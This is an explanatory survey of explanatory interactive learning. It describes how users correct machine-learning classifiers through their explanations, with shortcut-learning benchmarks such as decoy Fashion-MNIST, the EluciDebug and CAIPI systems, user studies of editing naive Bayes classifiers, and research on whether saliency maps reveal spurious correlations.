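# Explanatory interactive learning: correcting models through their explanations

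## What it means to correct a model through its explanation

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a way of training machine-learning models in which a person corrects the reasons behind a model's predictions as well as the predictions themselves. The model produces a prediction with an explanation, usually the input with its most influential parts highlighted. The person marks the parts that should not have influenced the prediction, and a training step then makes the model rely on them less. Researchers developed the method because a model can make correct predictions by using patterns that hold only in its training data, and checking the predictions alone will not reveal this.

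Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, trained a network to sort small greyscale pictures of clothing into ten kinds. They first added a grey patch to a corner of every picture, and in the training pictures the shade of the patch indicated the kind of garment. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* by Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), a fuller report on the same experiment, gives the network's accuracy on the training pictures as 97%. Accuracy fell to 48% on test pictures with patches of random shade. Blind guessing would score about 10%, so the network had learned something about clothes, but it relied heavily on the patch.

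This dataset, decoy Fashion-MNIST, has become a standard test for the field. It contains 70,000 images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels, with a 4 by 4 square added in a randomly chosen corner. The square covers about 2% of the image. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this method on handwritten digits. In the training set, the square's grey level is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 0 has a white square and every 9 a dark grey one. In the test set, the grey level is random. Decoy Fashion-MNIST uses the class of garment in place of the digit.

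Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues later reran the clothing test in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) and got 99.5% accuracy in training but 58.3% at test. Without squares in the data, test accuracy was 89.1%, so the squares lowered it by about 31 points. The figures vary between set-ups, but the collapse persists.

### Shortcuts, and why accuracy hides them

The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures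 made the same way, but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of appearance. The training data allowed this because shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the correct label.

Ordinary testing cannot tell such rules apart. Practitioners normally split one dataset at random into a training set and a test set, so a feature accidentally tied to the label in one is tied to it in the other too. Had Teso and Kersting held back some of their patched training pictures for testing, the network would very likely have looked excellent. Ross and colleagues add that the same problem undermines the usual way of tuning a model, because validation accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere if the validation data share the misleading feature.

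Models can learn to rely on irrelevant features that nobody deliberately put in the data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its explanations gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Schramowski and colleagues found an image classifier that recognized horses partly by a source tag in the bottom left corner, because only the horse photographs had one.

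*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. A task maps input features to a target, and only some of those features are relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between any other input feature and the target is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water, so a model can learn to classify the background. Others come from how the data was gathered, as when only the waterbird photographs bear a photographer's signature. The grey patches create a correlation of this second kind, but researchers added them on purpose.

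The words "as intended" matter in this definition because the goal determines which features are relevant. If the goal were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious, even though the images and labels would look the same. Training rewards only correct labels, so a model tends to rely on whichever predictive feature is easier to learn or less noisy. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making the dataset much larger does not remove this problem. Information about which features should count has to come from outside the data, and in XIL a person provides it.

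### The loop

XIL extends active learning, an older method for saving on labels. In its common form the model starts with a small set of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. Labels cost money or an expert's time, so a program picks the example from which the model stands to learn most, often the one it is least certain about. A person labels it, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. The person never sees what the model has learned so far or what difference the last label made. Teso and Kersting kept this cycle and added explanations to it:

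1. A selection rule picks an example from the pool.
2. The current model predicts its label.
3. An explanation method works out which parts of the example drove the prediction.
4. A person sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects what is wrong.
5. The program turns the correction into training material, adds the example to the labelled set and trains the model again.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. Friedrich and colleagues reduce it to four modules (select, explain, obtain, revise) and treat most XIL methods as different choices for each module. In practice, people often work in batches. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging session in which the user reviews a number of items before a single model update. The user may therefore correct the same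 fault many times before the model changes.

The person's response in step 4 depends on which of three cases comes up. Suppose the picture shows a boot. If the model predicts "boot" and the explanation highlights the boot, the model is right for the right reasons and the person does nothing. If it predicts "bag", it is wrong for the wrong reasons and the person supplies the correct label, as in active learning. If it predicts "boot" but the explanation highlights the grey patch, the model is right for the wrong reasons and the person corrects the explanation.

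Active learning can't correct a model that relies on the patch but still labels the boot correctly. The person can only send back a label, and the label "boot" agrees with the prediction, so it confirms the faulty rule. The problem is worse if the selection rule favours uncertain cases, since a model with a reliable shortcut will be confident about the pictures that would expose it. A correction lets the person send back more than a label. Teso and Kersting define it as the set of parts that have a non-zero weight in the explanation and that the user believes to be irrelevant, which for the boot are the pixels of the patch.

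Such a correction marks what the model should ignore, but not what it should use instead. Friedrich and colleagues think people can more easily mark what is irrelevant than what is relevant, because the irrelevant part of an image is usually much larger. They also point out that rewarding a model for using the right region does not guarantee that it stops using the wrong one.

The scheme discards some information. Teso and Kersting treat the explanation of a wrong prediction as necessarily wrong and ask only for the correct label. But Ross and colleagues show a handwritten 7 that their network classified as a 3 because of the square in the corner. A user who saw that explanation could identify the fault, but under the three-case rule would give only the label. Schramowski and colleagues concede that explanations of wrong predictions may carry a useful signal, and leave this to future work.

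### How the model's reasons become visible

Most of this work uses attributions, which are explanations that score each part of the input by its contribution to the prediction. For images, researchers show these scores as heat maps called saliency maps. Three attribution methods appear repeatedly in this work.

The simplest explanations are input gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input value. A large derivative at a pixel means that a slight change there would shift the prediction. The method needs a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and takes about as much computation as making one prediction. But gradients can shrink towards zero when the model gives its answer a probability near 1, even at pixels that matter.

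LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, works on any classifier because it only needs the outputs. It divides the input into pieces a person can recognize (words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image) and creates many variants with random pieces switched off. It records the classifier's output for each variant, then fits a linear model with at most K non-zero weights, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Because the variants are random, two runs can disagree. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times per prediction and kept the pieces it picked most often. LIME is also slow. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation on the decoy digits on a laptop, compared with 0.000045 seconds for gradients, though they offer these timings only as a rough guide.

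Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, then the usual architecture for images. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes a weight for each map by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to the map and averaging it over the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap has the same resolution as the grid, which was 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a 16-pixel square, so a small watermark may show up only as a highlighted corner.

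The choice of explanation method matters because a user can only correct what the explanation displays. Ross and colleagues added measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that the flower measurements revealed the diagnosis. Blanking out the flower columns cut test accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the model clearly used them. Gradients showed this, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, give another example, a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the prediction, and a user would have no specific region to mark.

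### Two lines of work that met in 2018

The idea of correcting a model's reasons is older than these methods. In the late 2000s, a group around Simone Stumpf and Margaret Burnett at Oregon State University studied ordinary users of software that learns from them, such as programs that sort email. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues reported that users had been willing to give these systems a lot of detailed feedback, and tested whether a learning algorithm could use it. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) treated the learned rules as a kind of program that the end user, a non-programmer, has to debug. By 2015, Kulesza, Burnett and others had turned this into design principles, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, and a prototype called EluciDebug,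 in which users adjusted the word weights of a simple email classifier. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) call explanatory debugging the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive learning.

Machine-learning researchers approached the problem through training. Some had already asked annotators to highlight the evidence for a label, but the annotators were not responding to anything the model had shown them. Ross and colleagues constrained the model's own explanation. Their right-reasons loss, an extra term in the training objective, grows when the input gradients are large at places an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The method worked on neural networks, which the email tools did not use. It had no user interface or back-and-forth with a user, and Ross and colleagues name putting humans in the loop as a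 promising next step.

Teso and Kersting took that step the following year. They cite both lines of work, and their algorithm, CAIPI, turns a user's correction into altered copies of the training example, so it can work with any model and any explanation method. EluciDebug, the explanatory debugging system, left users to find the emails they wanted to correct, whereas CAIPI uses the selection rule of active learning to choose cases for them. Users can also no longer set a weight directly. A correction in XIL only influences the next round of training, and the model may not change as the user wanted.

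### Who does the correcting

Papers in this field speak of "the user", and the word covers very different sources of corrections.

End users are laypeople adapting a system to their own needs. When a user decides that a colleague's message about baseball is personal and not work, there is no higher authority to check with, so their corrections on questions of preference are hard to call wrong. Users may still misread the explanation or overlook something in it.

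Domain experts judge the model against their knowledge of the subject. In Schramowski and colleagues' main experiment, a network identified diseased sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy, but Grad-CAM showed that for infected samples it focused on the gel underneath the leaf. A plant physiologist judged that the background is always a wrong reason, and the team applied this one general judgement to the whole dataset by creating masks that mark the pixels the model should ignore in each image. Schramowski and colleagues describe the interaction as simulated. They also warn that scientific experts do not always know the right reasons. In the early stages of the leaf disease, before anything is visible to the eye, even a specialist cannot say for certain what a valid explanation would be.

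Simulated users are programs that supply corrections from stored masks. This is easy on decoy Fashion-MNIST because the researchers know where they put each patch. Teso and Kersting assume that the program's corrections are correct and complete, and note that real ones may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts. Their paper includes a study with 17 students, but the students only watched a model learn and answered questions about it. None of them corrected an explanation, and neither did any of the 106 participants in the larger study that Schramowski and colleagues ran two years later. The accuracy gains that both papers report on decoy Fashion-MNIST therefore measure what training can do with perfect corrections. Experiments with people are needed to find out how many of the patches a person would notice.

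## Letting users edit the reasons of a simple classifier

Researchers tested explanatory debugging with people who corrected explanations themselves, though on much simpler models than image networks. Their 2015 prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an ordinary mail program with a folder for each topic. A classifier predicts a folder for every new message, and the program shows which words the prediction is based on. A user who disagrees with the importance the classifier gives a word drags a bar up or down, and the classifier changes immediately.

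*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* motivates its design with the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her colleague Bob's messages to go to the "sports" folder if they mention hockey and to the "project" folder if they concern work. If she files one of Bob's hockey messages under "sports", the training example is ambiguous because either the topic or the sender could explain her choice. More examples would resolve the ambiguity, but the hockey season may be over before they arrive. With editable explanations, Alice can add words she knows are relevant and remove those she knows are not.

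### Seven principles

Three of the design principles concern explanations. An explanation should describe the model truthfully (soundness), include everything the model uses (completeness), and not overwhelm the user. These requirements conflict. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes it easier to follow, but the explanation is unsound because it describes a different model. Listing only the ten strongest words out of 10,000 keeps an explanation short but makes it incomplete.

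EluciDebug deals with the conflict by shrinking the model instead of the explanation. Its designers decided that users should never start with more than 50 words, then found in tests that the classifier did no better with 50 than with 10. So the program begins with the ten words that best separate the folders, and users can add more. One panel explains the prediction for the selected message with a word cloud and a chart of folder sizes. Larger words in the cloud favour one folder more strongly, and folder sizes also affect the prediction. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Only these bars are editable.

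The other four principles concern corrections:

- **Actionable.** The user edits the explanation itself, so she does not have to work out which separate control would produce the change she wants.
- **Reversible.** Users can make a classifier worse, so EluciDebug has an undo button with no limit on the number of steps.
- **Always honoured.** People stop correcting a system that appears to ignore them. An earlier algorithm from the same group blended the user's weight for a word with its own estimate, and users found this frustrating because it seemed to disobey them.
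- **Visible in small steps.** After each edit, arrows show which confidence scores rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder changed.

### How an edit enters the classifier

EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, a standard method for sorting text. To score a folder, the classifier takes the folder's share of the training messages and multiplies it by the probability of each word in the new message, once for every time the word occurs. The folder with the highest score wins. The probability of word w in folder c is

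Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here F is the number of times w occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is the number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Without p, a single word that never occurred in the folder would make the whole product zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier knows. When a user drags a bar upwards, EluciDebug increases p for that word in that folder, as if the user had seen the word there more often than it occurs in the training messages.

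Suppose the classifier has a vocabulary of 50 words, and its training data contain 100 word occurrences in each of two folders, hockey and baseball. "Goal" occurs once in hockey and never in baseball. With every p set to 1, the word's probability is (1 + 1) / (50 + 100) = 2/150 in hockey and 1/150 in baseball, so each "goal" in a message doubles the odds of hockey over baseball. A user who knows that baseball has no goals raises the hockey value of p to 10. The hockey probability becomes (10 + 1) / (59 + 100) = 11/159, and the ratio rises from 2 to about 10.4. A message that contains the word twice then has its odds multiplied by about 108.

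The edit also affects messages that never mention goals. The hockey denominator has grown from 150 to 159, so every other word's hockey probability falls by about 6%. For a message made up of ten other known words, the odds of hockey against baseball drop by about 44%. Usually the message will still go to the same folder, but a borderline one can move from hockey to baseball.

A fixed p would also lose its influence over time. At first the edit makes "goal" 5.2 times as probable in hockey as it would otherwise be. If the folder grew to 1,000 counted occurrences, ten of them "goal", the same edit would make it only 1.8 times as probable. EluciDebug therefore rescales p as new labels arrive, keeping constant both the ratio of p to F for the word and the ratio of the sum of p to the sum of F. In the example, p would rise to 100, the sum of p would rise to 590, and the probability would stay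 at 11/159. This preserves the user's correction, but it also means that more training data will not reduce the effect of a mistaken edit.

### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

The team evaluated EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and a control group of 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only label messages. Both groups started with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones, all from public newsgroups. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

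People with the word controls used them heavily, on average adding 34.5 words, removing 8.2 and adjusting the importance of words 18.3 times. They removed 7.4 of the ten words the program had chosen at the start. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

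| Average result | Words and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 gain per action, same words | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 when retrained on all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The advantage of 0.85 over 0.77 depends partly on the control group's classifier being limited to ten words, which the program reselected after each label. The limit was meant to keep explanations readable, but this group saw no explanations. Participants who could edit the words finished with about 36 on average. When the researchers later retrained each participant's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled, the control group scored higher, with 0.94. This second comparison ignores the word edits, so it compares classifiers trained on 47 labels in the editing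 group with classifiers trained on 182 in the control group. The experiment did not test a full vocabulary combined with many labels and a few edits, although the researchers suggest that some mixture may work best where labelling is quick.

The claim that users corrected mistakes "up to twice as efficiently" refers to the gain per action. The researchers divided each person's improvement in F1 by their number of labels, additions, removals and adjustments, which gave 0.34% for the editing group and 0.16% for the control group. With all words, the advantage shrank to about one and a half times (0.97% against 0.65%). This measure counts a label and a considered change to a word equally, but in the same half hour the control group performed about 182 actions and the editing group about 108, so twice the gain per action does not mean users need half the time. Dividing by the total also lowers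 the score of people who keep going after the easy gains are gone. The benefit per action also appears in a fairer comparison, after equal numbers of actions, where the editing group did as well or better.

The 52% gain in understanding is the difference between the last two scores in the table. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told these were the classifier's only training data. They then had to say which topic it would assign to each of 12 new messages, and why. The researchers had written each new message so that a single factor determined the classifier's choice: an obvious word, a word with no natural connection to the topic, or the relative size of the folders. A grader who did not know each participant's group scored only the reasons, giving two points for each correct one.

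Both groups did well on obvious words. Most of the difference between them came from the unconnected words, where the editing group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8. This is encouraging for detecting shortcuts, since a person would not guess that a classifier uses a word like "Posting" to recognize the atheism newsgroup. But only the editing group had a list of important words during the test, like the one in the program, so its score reflects how well people could read such an explanation as well as what they had learned in half an hour. Neither group understood folder size. The editing group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on those questions, and most people in both groups got all of them wrong.

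### Corrections that made predictions worse

Earlier prototypes had shown that editing could easily go wrong. In 2010, Kulesza and colleagues tested AutoCoder, a program that learns to sort segments of interview transcripts into categories such as "Seeking Information". Users could highlight the words or combinations of words that justified a category, and the program added them to the classifier with a high weight. Seventy-four people each tried two of four versions. One version gave more detail about the classifier's rules, including how the absence of a word affected a prediction. Another gave more detail about its output, with a pie chart of its confidence and a display of how often it chose each category. A third gave both kinds of detail, and the fourth gave neither.

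To isolate the value of the reasons, the researchers compared each classifier with one that received the same person's labels but not their reasons. Only the version with extra detail about output produced a significant improvement, with an average F1 gain of 18%, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. In the other three versions, many changes did "more harm than good", and the reasons made no significant difference on average.

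It is unclear why the version with both kinds of detail failed when the one with less succeeded. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the number of displays confused people into giving harmful corrections. Many participants could not follow the explanations about absent words, although a sound explanation of that classifier had to include them. (EluciDebug's formula avoids this problem because only words that occur in a message enter the product.) One participant also reported using the confidence chart to choose a category when unsure, in which case the label only returns the model's own guess to it as new evidence.

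Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, looked more closely at where people get stuck. Twenty-two students without a computer science background worked in pairs, so that their conversation would reveal their reasoning. The pairs sorted emails from the energy company Enron into five folders. They could ask the program questions such as "Why will this message be filed to Personal?" and received a chart of words with bars they could drag between "Required" and "Forbidden".

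In 40 minutes, the average pair ran into 29 obstacles and filed only 16 messages. The most common obstacle, at 40% of the total, was choosing which word to change. The messages contained about 6,000 different words, and one pair considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn without finding one that clearly belonged to a single folder. Another 28% of obstacles concerned how a change would affect other predictions. Participants had much less trouble using the bars. Of their requests for information, 42% were for concrete advice on repairing the classifier: which word to change, by how much, and what would happen next.

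The program could not easily give that advice. Sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far a parameter must move to alter a result, can find changes that would send the current message to the right folder. But there are infinitely many such changes, and the analysis does not identify which ones will also improve predictions for future mail. An edit that makes sense for the current message can therefore lower overall accuracy.

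Some valid corrections made the classifier worse through what Kulesza and colleagues call the popularity effect. Suppose a user deals with one folder at a time and begins with Systems, whose messages contain easily recognized words such as "Windows" and "McAfee". The classifier soon has many examples from Systems and can estimate its vocabulary well. The other folders have only a few messages each, so their estimated vocabularies are too narrow, and a new message looks unlikely to belong to any of them unless it closely resembles one already there. The classifier then sends almost everything to Systems. If the user tries to correct this by adjusting words for a message in one of the smaller folders, that folder's estimated vocabulary can become even narrower. In the study, a few changes sometimes moved dozens of messages into the wrong folder.

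The researchers could not determine how accurate the final classifiers were, because the participants were sorting strangers' mail and could not be expected to choose the same folders as the original owners. The participants rated their own success at a median of three out of five.

EluciDebug's design addresses several of these complaints. Ten starting words are easier to choose from than 6,000, and the arrows and grey backgrounds show what each edit has changed. The popularity effect is harder to address. EluciDebug shows the size of each folder and how that size affects the prediction, but users understood this part of the classifier least. The 2015 experiment also had only two folders, which started with equal numbers of messages, so it was an easy test of whether users could avoid the problem.

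### Why deep networks have no bars to drag

Naive Bayes suits such editing because it has one adjustable number for each word in each folder, and the same number serves as the explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies of people correcting language-processing models. They conclude that users can adjust a model's parameters directly when the model is transparent and the explanation shows those parameters in an understandable form. They add that it is hard to explain complex models in a way that is sound, complete and still readable, as EluciDebug requires.

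A deep network has no single parameter for the grey patch in the clothing pictures. A pixel's saliency score is calculated through many layers for one picture. Many changes to the network's weights would lower that score, and most would affect other pictures too. A user also cannot set a pixel's importance once for the whole dataset, because "goal" is the same word in every message, but a corner pixel may belong to the patch in one picture and to plain background in the next.

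A possible way round this is to fit a decision tree to the network's predictions and let people edit the tree. But the tree only approximates the network, and editing it leaves the network unchanged. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, present CoExplain, which addresses the second problem by converting the edited tree back into a network. Each test in the tree, such as whether a house's living area exceeds some threshold, becomes a pair of neurons that contain the threshold as an adjustable constant. Later layers combine the tests as the tree's branches do. CoExplain can then use training data to refine the thresholds while keeping the user's structure, or to reorganize the tree with a penalty for departing from the user's version.

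In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and CoExplain's assistance led to fewer edits and less time spent on them. A preliminary study with 14 students who edited rules by hand had shown that people needed assistance. Accuracy stalled despite repeated revisions, and the students often did not know where to set a threshold. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni likewise report that laypeople are poor at adjusting weights, even when they can tell which features are wrong.

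CoExplain also depends on named inputs, such as living area or resting blood pressure. An image classifier that works from raw pixels has no such inputs to put in a rule. For models whose parameters users cannot edit, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe two alternatives, changing the training data or the training process. Both usually require retraining the model, so the user does not get the immediate response that EluciDebug provided.

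## Choosing which predictions and explanations to show

Users of an XIL system can correct only the faults that the displayed cases reveal, so it matters whether a program picks those cases, as in CAIPI, or the users do, as in EluciDebug.

### Uncertain and confident predictions

With two classes, the usual selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose two predicted probabilities are closest. For example, the classifier that recognized horses partly by a source tag might give a tagged photograph a 99% probability of showing a horse, and an untagged one, with the animal half hidden, 55%. The rule would pick the untagged photograph. Its explanation can't highlight a tag, so the user could help the model recognize half-hidden horses but wouldn't learn that it relies on the tag.

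An alternative is to show a random sample of confident, correct predictions. If a shortcut drives 5% of them, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. The larger sample takes more of the user's attention, and about 57 of the 60 cases would not involve the shortcut. Their labels would teach the model little because it already predicts them correctly. Input gradients can also shrink towards zero on confident predictions, which complicates this approach.

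Teso and colleagues argued in 2022 that selection rules should limit requests for explanation corrections to cases where labels are not enough, and should find the cases where corrections would be most informative. To their knowledge, this problem was then "completely unexplored".

### Narrative bias

Over a session, users see a series of predictions and explanations and form a view of how good the model is. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call this series a narrative in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* and argue that it can make the model look better than it is. Uncertainty sampling repeatedly selects examples from regions where the model is uncertain, so it misses the mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, known as unknown unknowns. The new labels make the model accurate in the sampled regions. The user then sees correct predictions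 with sensible explanations and may conclude that the model works everywhere.

One experiment demonstrates this with 941 blue points and 100 red points on a plane, where the red points form a five-by-five grid of small clusters. After training on about ten examples, a classifier has found a few red clusters and labels the rest of the plane blue. Uncertainty sampling then picks points around the edges of those clusters. In the fuller version of the work, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), it had still not queried any of the undiscovered clusters after 140 rounds.

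This second paper defines narrative bias as the average loss on the cases shown minus the expected loss over all data. The experiments use F1 instead, subtracting the score on the test set from the score on the queried cases, so a positive value means the user saw a flattering selection. Uncertainty sampling scored 0.34 on the coloured points. But on 12 of 15 real datasets its value was negative, which means the model did worse on the cases the user saw than on the test set. Teso and Kersting had expected this more familiar problem, because rules that look for informative cases pick those where the model is probably wrong, which makes the user somewhat less satisfied. A flattering selection requires a model that makes many confident mistakes, which Popordanoska and colleagues say are common when one class is rare or when the data change over time.

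### Giving the user a summary to search with

Explanatory guided learning lets the user pick the cases with the help of a global explanation, a simple model that approximates the classifier's behaviour on all inputs. After each round of training, a program fits a small set of rules to the classifier's predictions and displays each rule with the examples it covers. The user looks for an example that a rule gets wrong and returns it with the correct label. The program adds it to the training set, retrains the classifier and produces new rules.

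The rules come from a decision tree, and there are usually 5 to 30 of them. One rule, from a hepatitis dataset, predicts death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with an alkaline phosphate value above 73. A doctor could judge this rule without looking through hundreds of patient records.

The user can only correct what the summary preserves, but a theoretical result in the paper limits the remaining error. Let ρ be the largest error that arises from replacing any classifier with its summary. An ideal teacher who sees only the summary can bring the classifier to within 2ρ of the correct one. The factor of two arises because the learned and correct classifiers may each differ from the same summary by ρ. If summaries can misrepresent 10% of cases, the guarantee allows a final error of up to 20%.

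In the experiments, a program with access to the true labels simulated the user. It tended to choose the least accurate rule and returned a random misclassified example covered by that rule. Each method started with five labelled examples and added one per round for 100 rounds. On the coloured points, guided learning averaged an F1 of 0.70 over the session, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty sampling and 0.55 for a variant that also favours typical examples. Guided learning without the summary, in which the simulated user only supplied examples of each class in turn, scored 0.47.

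Results on real data were mixed. Guided learning did better than both active learning rules on a credit dataset (0.64 against 0.61) but worse on phoneme recordings (0.63 against 0.69 and 0.71). Popordanoska and colleagues also flipped the labels of 10 out of 100 clusters in the real datasets to create confident mistakes. Even then, guided learning did worse than active learning on the modified banknote data (0.77 against 0.83 and 0.85).

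The narrative bias figures are less informative about the method. The simulated user deliberately chose mistakes, so F1 on the queried cases was often zero, which made the bias equal to the negative of the test F1. On a census dataset, for example, test F1 was 0.64 and the bias was −0.64. Some values for other methods on the modified datasets reach 17.89, which is hard to interpret because a difference between two F1 scores cannot exceed 1.

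The researchers also simulated less attentive users, who chose the worst rule only 50 to 80% of the time, and performance stayed close to that of the attentive user. But even these users always returned a real mistake once they had chosen a rule that covered one. The experiments did not include people, who may misread a rule or fail to recognize an error.

Searching for mistakes also works poorly against some shortcuts. On the clothing pictures, a rule that linked each shade of grey patch to a garment would be right about every training picture, so the user would find no mistake to return. An expert could still object to the rule itself, or make a new picture that breaks it. Popordanoska and colleagues allow for invented counterexamples, but their simulation only picks existing ones. They present guided learning as a supplement to program-led selection, and suggest showing a global explanation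 occasionally or when new labels stop having much effect.

### Grouping saliency maps

Rules of this kind do not suit image models that work from raw pixels. Another way to summarize their behaviour is to collect many saliency maps and look for repeated patterns. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, call their version spectral relevance analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioner.)

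The analysis begins with saliency maps for many images, usually from one class. A program shrinks the maps to a common size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to find groups whose maps are closely linked to each other and only weakly linked to the rest. A person looks at a few images from each group and judges what the model is using in them and whether it should be using it.

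For the horse classifier, the analysis separated images in which the relevance fell on a horse and rider from images in which it fell on the source tag. This showed that the classifier repeatedly relied on the tag, so users did not have to find the pattern one photograph at a time. The analysis treats confident and uncertain predictions alike, so it does not overlook confident ones as uncertainty sampling does.

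Grouping works best when a shortcut keeps appearing in the same place. The grey patches in the clothing data are in random corners, so their maps would probably fall into several groups. A person also has to recognize that a group of maps with bright corners indicates a fault.

### Whether people notice a visible shortcut

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps reveal a shortcut and whether people act on what the maps show. For the first test, they trained a network on images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

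They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with reference maps that put all the weight on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 when the reference map followed the network's own attributions for the background alone. Against a stricter reference that weighted the whole background evenly, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1. Overall, the maps did show that the background mattered.

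In the study with people, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason.

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
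| Model with a spurious signal | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, while Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a neutral image to the real one. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for the normal model and the one with the shortcut. With the other two methods, ratings of the shortcut model were lower but varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. People rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they saw wrong predictions, a cue that is missing when a model is right for the wrong reasons.

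Most participants in the study who saw the shortcut model said that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Many apparently noticed something wrong without concluding that the model was unfit for sale. This is more encouraging for XIL, because a correction interface would only need them to mark the region they found odd, which is easier than deciding whether to sell a model.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts

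Pointing out a strange region is easier for someone who already knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separated this case from one in which the user has no warning. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions:

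- SmoothGrad saliency maps.
- Concept activation scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a property that someone has defined in advance, such as stripes.
- A ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. In the informed group, who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible. Saliency maps, the usual explanation in XIL, helped neither group.

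The paper's technical tests help to explain why. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. To check that a model relied on one of these signals, they added the signal to images that the model had not assigned to that class and counted how many it then did. They called a model defective if more than 85% changed, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

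When a test image contained the tag or stripes, saliency maps from defective models generally highlighted them. The blur was harder to detect. On images without the planted signal, explanations from defective and normal models did not differ enough to identify the defective ones conclusively. Saliency maps also produced false alarms, highlighting a signal that the model did not rely on. In XIL, a user who trusted such a map would spend time correcting a fault the model did not have.

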